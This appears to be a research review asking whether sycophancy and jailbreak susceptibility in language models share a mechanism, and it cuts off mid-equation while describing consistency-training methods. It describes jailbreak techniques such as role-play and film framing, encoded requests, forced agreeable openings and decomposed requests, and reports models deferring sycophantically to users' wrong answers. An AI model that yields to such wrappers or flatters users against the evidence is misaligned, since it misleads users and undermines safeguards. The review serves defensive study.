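# Do Sycophancy and Jailbreak Susceptibility Share a Mechanism in Language Models?

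## The two failures and what sharing a mechanism would mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers turn these networks into chat assistants by training them to answer questions helpfully and to refuse harmful requests. These assistants have two well-known weaknesses, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Sycophancy is giving a worse or less accurate answer because it matches what the user believes or wants. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it refuses when the user asks directly. Several research groups describe both as one failure, a sensitivity to parts of the prompt that should not matter. That description could be correct even if the two weaknesses share no mechanism inside the model.

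Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, give an example of each failure. The sycophancy example is a multiple-choice question about how inflation affects saving. The correct answer is D, that inflation discourages saving. A second version of the prompt adds a line asserting that the answer is C, that inflation forces households to save more. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reasoned its way to C on this version, even after training meant to prevent this. The jailbreak example is a request for a phishing script, which the model refuses when asked directly. A second version presents the same request as role-play, as a scene for a film, and a copy of Qwen3-8B with similar training against jailbreaks wrote the scene.

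In each pair, the clean prompt is the bare question or request, and the wrapped prompt is the version with the suggestion or the film frame. The cue is the added text. The economics question keeps its original wording when wrapped and gains one line, but the film version rewords the harmful request, so deleting a sentence would not recover the clean prompt.

### How a chat model learns to answer and to refuse

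*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the family a convenient example. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has had no dedicated training as an assistant.

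Everything after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. The common method today is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model on people's preferences, then trains the chat model to score well with it. Olmo 3's post-training ends with a round of reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks where a program can check the answer.

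In this recipe, Ettinger and colleagues mix safety prompts into the other training data instead of giving refusal its own stage. Safety data makes up about 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and about 12,000 of its 200,000 preference pairs. The stages that teach the model to refuse therefore also teach it to write code, follow formatting instructions and chat. Too much refusal training causes over-refusal, where the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

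### Reading and changing a model's internals

As a network processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. These vectors make up the residual stream, and most research on the inner workings of sycophancy and jailbreaks focuses on it.

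A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies, such as the tendency to refuse. One simple way to find the refusal direction is to take the average activations over prompts where the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts where it complies. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) says there is a large body of evidence that language models represent many features as linear directions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, and it can succeed on information the model never uses. Steering instead intervenes on the computation, by adding a direction to the activations or removing it, to see whether behaviour changes.

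Patching is another intervention, in which the researcher saves the model's activations from one prompt and writes them over its activations on another. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, did this with exam questions on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Without patching, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time. When activations from the prompt without the suggestion replaced those from the prompt with it at every layer, the rate rose to 86%. Patching only one middle layer gave 65%. Much of the suggestion's effect therefore depends on how the model processes the prompt, and no single layer they tried accounted for all of it.

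### Measuring the two failures

For sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, a common measure is the biased reasoning rate (BRR), which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, define as a difference between two frequencies:

BRR = P(suggested wrong answer | wrapped prompt) − P(suggested wrong answer | clean prompt)

BRR subtracts the rate on clean prompts because models sometimes pick the wrong answer even when the prompt doesn't suggest it. Suppose a model picks the suggested wrong answer in 35 of 100 wrapped prompts and picks that same answer in 8 of 100 clean ones. Its BRR is 0.35 − 0.08 = 0.27. If training then lowers the BRR to 0.18, the ratio of after to before is 0.18 / 0.27, or about 0.67, so a third of the effect is gone.

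A model's BRR depends on the cue. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chua and colleagues measured a BRR of 23% when the user suggested an answer, 14% when the prompt contained an irrelevant fact that suggested one option, and 67% when it contained a written argument for the wrong option.

A low rate can also mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separately measures, in log-odds, how far a suggestion pushes the model and how large a lead the model's own answer had beforehand. The answer flips to the suggested one only if the push at least equals the lead. If a suggestion pushes two models by 2 units, one with a lead of 1 can flip but one with a lead of 4 cannot, even though the suggestion affected both equally. Across the models tested, post-training multiplied the typical lead by a factor of roughly two to twenty, and models with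 larger leads flipped less often, although suggestions pushed them no less.

The standard measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. The measured rate can depend more on who or what judges the answers than on anything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate the request into a little-used language. The average ASR was 96.0% when the judge only looked for missing refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. In one set of 50 answers that Nguyen and colleagues checked, 31 only translated the request back into English.

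An attack's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

Unlike BRR, ASR usually has no clean-prompt rate subtracted from it. This matters little when models refuse nearly all direct requests, but not all models do. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 harmful requests with no wrapper, 100 times each, and the stricter language-model judge rated at least one answer successful for half of the requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that even two ASRs can be compared only when the quantities behind them are comparable and the measurements are valid. Comparing a fall in ASR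 with a fall in BRR is harder still to justify, and equal percentage falls are weak evidence that the two failures shrank by the same amount.

### Three senses of "shared mechanism"

The claim that sycophancy and jailbreaks share a mechanism can mean at least three things, each with different predictions. A shared description means that both failures can be described as a change in behaviour between clean and wrapped prompts. A shared origin means that the same part of training produces both. A shared component, the strongest sense, means that the same internal features or circuits (sets of connected parts that carry out a task) cause both.

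| Sense | Transfer of training | Overlap of internal features | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared description | None predicted; one method may work on each failure with its own examples | None predicted | None predicted |
| Shared origin | Changing the responsible training data moves both failures; later training against one may leave the other alone | Possible, not required | Both failures change at the same training stage, and with the same changes of recipe |
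| Shared component | Training that alters the component changes both failures, whichever one supplied the examples | Required; intervening on the component moves both | Likely where the component's strength varies between models |

Sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility are easy to describe in the same way, because nearly any mistake that depends on part of the prompt can be expressed as a pair of prompts, one with that part (the wrapped prompt) and one without it (the clean prompt). The description does suggest a training method. Consistency training teaches a model to treat the wrapped prompt as it treats the clean one, by matching either its answers (bias-augmented consistency training, BCT) or its activations (activation consistency training, ACT).

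If BCT reduces both sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility, that does not show that they share a mechanism. The training signal in BCT contains only the answers the model should give, so training can close the gap between wrapped and clean behaviour through any available internal change. It would close both gaps even if their causes were unrelated.

Training on one failure and testing on another is a harder test, but it isn't decisive. After Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore a user's suggested answer, its BRR fell to 29% of its earlier value on prompts containing a wrongly labelled example, but only to 89% on prompts containing a bad argument, although both problems fit the clean-and-wrapped description equally well. The BRR also fell to 41% of its earlier value on prompts where a black square had marked the right answers in earlier examples and now marked a wrong one,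 a bias that Chua and colleagues think plausibly works by a different mechanism. Training may also transfer because two failures need the same correction, which is how Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) interpret their own results in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. A model that has learned to resist misleading context might do so in both settings, even if the context had misled it through different mechanisms.

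Claims that sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility share an origin need evidence from the training stages. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence of this kind, but only for sycophancy, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The rate at which Olmo 3 7B dropped a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after preference training. Training on one large part of the preference data produced a rate of 35%, while training on the same part with the "better" and "worse" labels swapped produced 0.6%. If the two failures share an origin, a swap like this should also change the jailbreak rate.

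Two failures growing at the same training stage is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's unsafe answers also increased at the preference stage, but that figure counts all unsafe answers rather than the change a jailbreak wrapper causes. The stage also uses hundreds of thousands of examples, so the two failures could have unrelated causes within it. Sycophancy itself may have more than one origin. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, while abandoning a stated answer when the user objected without giving a reason came largely from post-training.

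The claim that two behaviors share a component is about causes inside the network, so it can't be inferred from both being called "sycophancy." Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that agreeing with a user's error and flattering the user lie along distinct directions, and that steering could strengthen or weaken either one without affecting the other. Gautam and colleagues report a shared mechanism in the residual stream, but it is shared by a group of training methods, including ACT, and they don't claim that sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility share it.

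Circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap heavily, so overlap between sycophancy and jailbreak circuits is evidence of a shared mechanism only when compared with a baseline. The usual measure divides the number of parts two circuits have in common by the number that appear in either, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 2 models, the circuits one search method found for any two of the tasks tested had overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00. The circuit for Boolean logic was identical to the circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. An overlap of 0.7 between sycophancy and jailbreak circuits could therefore be no higher than the overlap between unrelated tasks.

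Testing whether one task's circuit can perform the other task is more informative than measuring how much the circuits overlap. Researchers keep that circuit running normally, patch everything outside it with activations from a corrupted prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied this test to two tasks, matching capitals to countries and naming the category a word belongs to, whose circuits had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, where 1 would be full reproduction, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories, a difference that the overlap figure could not show.

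General capability is an obvious confounder in correlations across models. Two failures could rise and fall together because some models are bigger and better trained than others. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that a single capability factor explained around 70% of the performance of common chat models across benchmarks, and that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it.

The most direct evidence for a shared component would be an intervention that is found using one failure and also reduces the other. A researcher would find a direction using sycophancy prompts alone, remove it while the model processes jailbreaks, and see the attack success rate fall. Removing a random direction of the same size should not lower the rate, and the model should still answer harmless requests as before.

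## The argument that both are failures to ignore irrelevant text

The argument that sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility are one failure starts from a condition that a well-behaved model should meet. Let x be the core request, such as an exam question or a request for a phishing script, and let w be the cue. Write f(x) for the model's response to the clean prompt and f(x, w) for its response to the wrapped prompt. If the cue has no bearing on the right response, the model should satisfy

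f(x, w) = f(x)

A function is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. Here, two responses count as the same if they give the same answer or both refuse, even in different words. A model that answers D by itself but C after the user suggests C isn't invariant to the suggestion. Likewise, a model isn't invariant to a fictional setting if it refuses to write a phishing script but writes one when told it is for a film. Sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility therefore have the same form, provided that the suggestion and the film really are irrelevant.

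Irpan and colleagues describe the model as "hijacked" by an adversarial wrapper in a jailbreak and by the user's opinion in sycophancy, though they acknowledge in the same passage that the two differ. In a blog post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues group user biases and jailbreak wrappers as "irrelevant cues" and suggest that alignment may sometimes mean "saying the same thing across situations".

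Han and colleagues call both problems failures of invariance. They contrast them with failures of "compression", in which a model has learned a safety fact but leaves it out of its response. Their example is a model that suggests a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, although these are a choking hazard at that age. Training against compression failures teaches the model to respond as if the prompt contained a warning that isn't there, which is the opposite of teaching it to ignore added text. Invariance therefore doesn't cover every safety failure, because some don't come from added text.

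*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general version, f(g(x)) = f(x), where g is any change to the prompt that shouldn't change the response. This covers rewording as well as added text. Sycophancy is the main example. Two prompts ask the same question but reveal different user preferences, and the model scores 0 if its answers are equivalent and −1 if they aren't. The same template covers sensitivity to paraphrase and bias based on a user's background.

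Pres and colleagues argue that such failures have a "common underlying cause" in standard training, which scores each response separately and never compares responses to related prompts. That would give sycophancy and jailbreaks a shared origin of a sort, but the paper also traces overconfidence and gaps in logical generalisation to the same cause. Its argument therefore gives no reason to expect a closer link between sycophancy and jailbreaks than between either and overconfidence.

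### Competing objectives

An older account, proposed in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), traces jailbreaks to two problems in training, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. One type of attack tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. Mismatched generalization occurs when safety training doesn't cover a kind of input that the model learned to handle in pretraining. For example, a model may be able to read a harmful request written in a standard computer encoding without having learned to refuse it.

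Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of 2023, and the attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tested. In control experiments, they replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another type of attack set rules that forbade the usual wording of a refusal, and reversing those rules removed its effect entirely. The greeting and the reversed rules are just as irrelevant to whether the request is harmful as the originals, so a general inability to ignore irrelevant text can't explain why only the originals worked.

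The account is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but adds that researchers do not sufficiently understand why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

Sycophancy fits the idea of competing objectives fairly well. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises earlier research that traced changed answers to a training signal rewarding agreeable answers over correct ones. A model trained to be both accurate and agreeable faces a conflict whenever the user is wrong. Jailbreaks involve different objectives, because there following instructions or continuing text conflicts with safety. A model can have both conflicts without using the same internal parts to settle them.

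The remedies differ as well. Developers want models to follow instructions, so they can't remove that side of the conflict. But a reward for agreeing with false statements is a flaw in the preference data, and developers can correct it. Blank and colleagues did this for one form of sycophancy by swapping the preference labels. Mismatched generalization has no obvious counterpart in sycophancy, because an opinion in plain English is a familiar kind of input.

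Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models agree to please the person reading their answer. They gave four models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two from Anthropic's Claude family, multiple-choice questions accompanied by a user's false claim. In one condition the model learned that the user would see its answer, and in the other that only an independent grader would. The claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions, even though separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer.

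This is good evidence against the idea that models tailor factual answers to their audience, but weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from. Training that rewarded agreement could have taught models to agree even when no user is there to approve.

### When a user's opinion is evidence

The invariance argument assumes that the user's opinion is irrelevant to the question. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption in *BASIL* and argue that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. Bayes' rule gives how much the agent should change its beliefs. It multiplies the prior probability of each option by the probability of seeing the evidence if that option were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

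Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2, and C and D 0.1 each. The user says B. This user is right 70% of the time, and the errors are spread evenly, so the chance of hearing "B" is 0.7 if B is correct and 0.1 if any other option is. Then

P(B | user says B) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

The probability of A falls to 0.06 / 0.22, or about 0.27. The model should switch to B, even though A was three times as likely at first. Sticking with A would make the model less accurate on average.

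The right response depends on how sure the model was and how reliable the user is. With these starting probabilities, B becomes more likely than A if the user is right more than half the time. If the model had instead started with 0.94 on A and 0.02 on each other option, it should keep A unless the user is right more than 94% of the time. Strict invariance is correct only if the user's opinion carries no information, which in this example means the user is right 25% of the time, the same as guessing.

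Common measures of sycophancy don't make this distinction. If A turns out to be correct, the switch to B counts towards the biased reasoning rate, although the model used its information properly. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how steeply the confidence a model expresses in a claim rises with the confidence the user expresses. A score of zero means the user's confidence has no effect, but a model that followed Bayes' rule would score above zero with any user who did better than guessing. Benchmarks also tend to have the user endorse a wrong option every time, so ignoring the user is the best policy on the test, even if it isn't with real users. Shapira and colleagues argue that the fair way to judge an answer is by how well the information available at the time supported it, since the model doesn't have the answer key.

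None of this makes sycophancy rational. Atwell and colleagues separate evidence from deference by comparing three versions of a prompt: one with no outside opinion, one with a prediction from an unspecified third party, and one with a prediction from the user. If a model's answer shifts more when the prediction is the user's, the extra shift is hard to justify as a response to evidence, unless users know more than third parties do. Atwell and colleagues found such shifts in several models, on tasks that involved forecasting conversations, judging the morality of actions and judging cultural acceptability.

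Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern on factual questions. An unsupported claim changed models' answers more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. A claim from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, changed them far more often than either. Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, and when the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that switched usually sided with the source. So these models treat claims in the prompt as evidence and are sensitive to its quality, but they give the user's word too much weight. The conference abstract of *Position* likewise says that models "overcondition on user framing", which implies that some conditioning would be fine.

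Making a model more invariant could therefore make it reject useful corrections. In a test where half the suggestions were right, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it was also far less likely to accept a good correction.

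Besides invariance, Pres and colleagues' framework includes equivariance, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), which means that a change to the prompt should change the response in a specified way. For instance, learning a new fact should change the answers to every question that depends on it. A user's opinion could fall under either rule, and the formulas don't determine which applies.

### When the context of a harmful request matters

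The context of a request can also be evidence about who is asking and what they will do with the answer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect. *FalseReject* (2025) argues that models should not simply refuse ambiguous queries like this, because refusals withhold useful information from people with harmless intentions. If a stated purpose can settle the ambiguity, it is relevant to how the model should respond.

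But anyone can make up a purpose, as Wybitul points out. Suppose 1% of the people who ask a sensitive question mean harm. Of the honest askers, 20% mention a profession that would justify the question, while 80% of the malicious ones claim such a profession because they have heard that it works. By Bayes' rule, the share of people making the claim who mean harm is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198), or about 4%, roughly four times the share among all askers. A user who offers an opinion on an exam question rarely has a comparable reason to lie.

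Wybitul proposes checking the context outside the chat. Providers would refuse sensitive requests by default and unlock categories of information for users who pass an identity check or hold a relevant certificate. A verified biosafety certificate is good evidence because few attackers could obtain one. On this view, the same professional context should change the response if the provider has verified it, but have little effect if the user has merely typed it.

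Even good evidence may not be enough to change the right decision. On a multiple-choice question, a model does best by picking the most likely option, so a modest shift in probability can change the answer. With a dangerous request, the size of the possible harm also matters. If p is the chance that the asker means harm, answering is worthwhile only when (1 − p) × benefit is greater than p × harm. At p = 1%, the harm must be less than 99 times the benefit. A truthful cue that halved p would raise the limit to 199 times, which is still far too low for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. The model should then refuse both the clean and the wrapped request, so f(x, w) = f(x) is the right rule even though the cue was informative.

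Fiction is a harder case because it changes some parts of the right response but not others. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies honesty norms only to sincere assertions. A model that plays a role or writes a persuasive essay on request therefore isn't lying. It may also explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. A fictional or conventional frame can change which answer is correct, but Anthropic's separate principles about harm still apply to the content.

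*Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of refusals to help people get around unjust rules, contains a useful test for a response, which is whether someone could extract dangerous knowledge from it and use that knowledge to cause harm in a completely different context. A convincing phishing message works just as well after someone copies it out of a screenplay. A scene about a victim realising that a caller has tricked her doesn't need a working script, so the film justifies writing the scene but not supplying the script. Invariance would produce over-refusal if it meant refusing the film request as flatly as the direct one. Irpan and colleagues avoid this reading by counting a reply as a refusal if it plays along with the role but withholds the harmful information.

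### Other differences between the two failures

A sycophantic answer is wrong, whereas a successful jailbreak can produce an answer that is more dangerous because it is accurate. Wei and colleagues make this point by distinguishing jailbreaks, which aim to elicit unsafe capabilities, from attacks that cause a model to make errors. Sycophancy affects what the model presents as true, while jailbreaks affect which requests it fulfills. A network could handle these separately, but the difference in outcome doesn't rule out a shared component that sets how much weight the user's words get.

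Another difference is that an attacker can try many wrappers and keep whichever works, while a sincere user states the opinion they happen to hold. Wei and colleagues allow for attackers who choose each new prompt after seeing the model's earlier responses. A low sycophancy rate means that f(x, w) = f(x) holds for most of the opinions in a test set, but a defence against jailbreaks has to make it hold for the worst wrapper an attacker can find.

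Average and worst-case results can differ greatly. In tests by Han and colleagues, existing jailbreak prompts got three models without extra defences to comply with 32% to 38% of harmful requests. When they trained a separate model to attack each one, the average success rate on models without extra defences rose to 97%. They tested sycophancy only on a fixed set of 6,000 prompt pairs, so their results don't show how far a determined user could push those models towards wrong answers.

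Some sycophancy and jailbreak failures have no cue to remove. Han and colleagues write that the wrapped prompt contains the clean one word for word, but their film example doesn't fit this description. An encoded request has no wrapper either, though Pres and colleagues' version of the formula can treat the encoding as a change of form. Wybitul describes a harder case, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking questions. The model may answer each question exactly as it would for anyone else, and so satisfy the invariance condition while still helping the attacker.

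A cue for sycophancy can be built into a question in much the same way. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) studies how the wording of a prompt conveys the user's commitment to a claim without a separate statement of opinion. For example, someone who asks why inflation makes households save more has assumed that it does. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a broader category, social sycophancy, that includes excessive praise and accepting the user's framing of a situation. The model's underlying judgement need not change in these cases, and whether the behaviour is wrong depends on the context. When a user shares a poem and hopes for praise, the request has no clean version with a known correct answer.

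### The framing as a guide to training

Supporters of the invariance framing can accept most of these objections, because they offer it mainly as a way to build training data. The cue only has to be irrelevant in the examples they choose. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy examples, the user prefers a wrong option, and their jailbreak examples use only requests that the model refused when asked directly but fulfilled when wrapped. This selection matters because a model that fulfils every harmful request, wrapped or not, also satisfies the formula. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe. They also note that a model might learn to ignore too much.

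Pres and colleagues likewise say they don't want perfectly consistent models, and accept that consistency could do harm where sensitivity to context is useful. They also consider the objection that their framework only moves the difficulty from specifying good responses to specifying which prompts should get matching responses. They answer that checking two responses for consistency is easier than writing an ideal response. This is convincing for an exam question with a wrong hint attached, but less so for a nurse's question about lethal doses, where the difficult decision is whether the request should get the same response with and without the stated profession.

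As a guide to training, the framing does not imply a common circuit, because the formula compares only a model's responses. Even within sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT worked about equally well but changed Gemma 3 4B differently. ACT kept the activations on clean and wrapped prompts close together, while BCT moved them further apart.

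## Training against each failure with the same method

Consistency training trains a model to satisfy the condition f(x, w) = f(x). Three research groups have used it against sycophancy and, in separate training runs, against jailbreaks. If the same fault inside the model caused both failures, a method that repaired it in one set of runs should work about as well in the other.

### Matching answers and matching activations

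BCT uses the model as its own teacher. Irpan, Turner and colleagues explain it in their blog post with a piece of arithmetic. The developer asks the model what 2+2 is and saves its answer, 4. The developer then adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that a maths expert usually answers 5, and fine-tunes the model to give the saved answer anyway. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

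L_BCT(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(y | x)

Here y is the saved answer, the sum runs over the wrapped prompts x, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, answers x with y. The loss falls as the saved answers become more likely. It doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if the model gets the clean question wrong, BCT trains it to repeat the mistake on the wrapped one.

Developers could train on answers from another source, but these go out of date. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on answers to sycophancy prompts from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT.

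ACT works on the model's activations as it reads the prompt and ignores its answers. Its loss is

L_ACT(θ) = average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − h_init,t,l(clean)‖²

where h is the residual stream vector at token position t after layer l. The double bars give the length of the difference between the two vectors, so the loss is zero only if they match everywhere. The clean activations come from the model as it was before training and stay fixed.

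This comparison makes sense only where the two prompts have the same tokens. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching every position, but training became unstable, so they matched only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. If a user's opinion comes before an exam question, that run contains the whole question. If a jailbreak adds text after a harmful request, the run can shrink to the marker that ends every prompt, and ACT no longer compares how the model processes the request. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens ACT against such jailbreaks, although ACT still reduced them.

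In a patching experiment by Irpan and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B avoided 86% of wrong suggestions. They treated the experiment as a simulation of a model with zero ACT loss, and attributed the remaining 14% to ordinary errors or to the model attending to the suggestion while writing its answer. ACT training raised the rate from 49% to only 64%, less than half the gain from patching. The two results may not be strictly comparable, because the paper's text describes patching every prompt token, while its diagram and the blog post describe patching only the shared closing tokens.

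### Equal on sycophancy, unequal on jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For sycophancy, they took questions from three public datasets and added a statement that the user preferred a wrong option. They then measured how often the trained model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU.

For jailbreaks, the researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and wrapped each in several ways. Some wrappers used role-play, some added text before or after the request, and some hid it in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean request but fulfilled the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs depending on the model. They tested on two other collections, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, using some wrappers from training and some new ones. A language model judged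 whether each reply was a refusal but did not score how useful a harmful answer was.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided, untrained | with ACT | with BCT | ClearHarm ASR, untrained | with ACT | with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
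| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

The two methods scored within 2.5 percentage points of each other on sycophancy for every model. BCT did better against jailbreaks on every model, by 10 to 49 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average attack success rate of 5.7% on ClearHarm and WildguardTest after BCT, compared with 38.1% after ACT. However, it answered 75.5% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT. Combining the methods gave almost the same results as BCT alone.

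Gemini 2.5 Flash is a poor model for comparing the two failures because it already avoided most wrong suggestions, and neither method had much effect on its sycophancy. Although ACT and BCT each improved Gemma 3 4B's sycophancy score by 11 or 12 points, ACT removed less than a fifth of its successful jailbreaks, while BCT removed more than three fifths. But on Gemma 2 27B, ACT reduced the attack success rate from 71.3% to 13.5%, so matching activations can work well against both failures in some models.

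A model trained with BCT can also take a shortcut on jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues' filtering left only refusals among the saved answers, so the model can lower its loss by refusing more often in general, whether or not it learns to ignore wrappers. ACT doesn't train on the wording of refusals, so some of BCT's lead may come from a greater readiness to refuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer harmless requests after BCT, which fits this explanation. But BCT cut Gemma 2 27B's ASR to 3.5% while its answers to harmless requests fell by less than 3 points on either test set, so the shortcut can't explain the whole effect.

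The sycophancy data allows a different shortcut. The user always prefers a wrong option, so a model could do well by avoiding whatever the user names. The MMLU test wouldn't detect this, because the user is always wrong there too.

### Two ways to repair the same failure

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally in Gemma 3 4B. But BCT increased the distance between the clean and wrapped activations, which ACT trains the model to reduce, and ACT barely reduced the BCT loss.

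A model can reach the same answer from different internal states. For example, it might still represent the user's opinion but cancel its effect in a later layer. ACT may also have failed to reduce the BCT loss for a simpler reason. That loss counts every word of the saved response, so a model could switch to the right option and still have a high loss if it explains the choice in different words.

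Gautam and colleagues repeated the comparison with two new methods that match other internal quantities. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the activations inside the MLP between the wrapped and clean prompts. Its loss is 1 − cos(h_wrapped, h_clean), averaged over tokens and layers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

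Attention consistency training (AttCT) makes each head spread its attention more similarly on clean and wrapped prompts. The weights a head gives to earlier tokens add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. AttCT reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and wrapped distributions, which is zero when they are identical and has a fixed maximum. Gautam, Shah and colleagues write in their blog post that the aim is for the model to attend identically whether or not the cue is there.

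Training with ACT, MLPCT or AttCT also reduced the other two methods' losses, while training with BCT mainly reduced its own. Gautam and colleagues ran 300 sycophancy prompts through the original Gemma 3 4B and each trained copy, and calculated the average shift in activations for each copy. At a middle layer, the shifts from ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had average cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 with one another. BCT's shift was nearly unrelated to theirs at that layer and partly opposed to them deeper in the network, with cosine similarities of −0.22 to −0.45.

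They also tested whether the shift from ACT caused the better answers, using questions on which the original model gave the user's wrong answer but the trained copies were right. Copying the activation from a single late layer of the ACT-trained model into the original corrected 78% of these answers.

All of this concerns one failure in one small model. It shows that two methods can reduce sycophancy through quite different internal changes.

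### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT saves its target answers once, before training begins. Han and colleagues argue that models then tend to memorise surface features of the examples and cope badly with new ones. In their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model writes a fresh response to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores that response token by token:

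δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | y_<t, wrapped) − log π_T(y_t | y_<t, clean)

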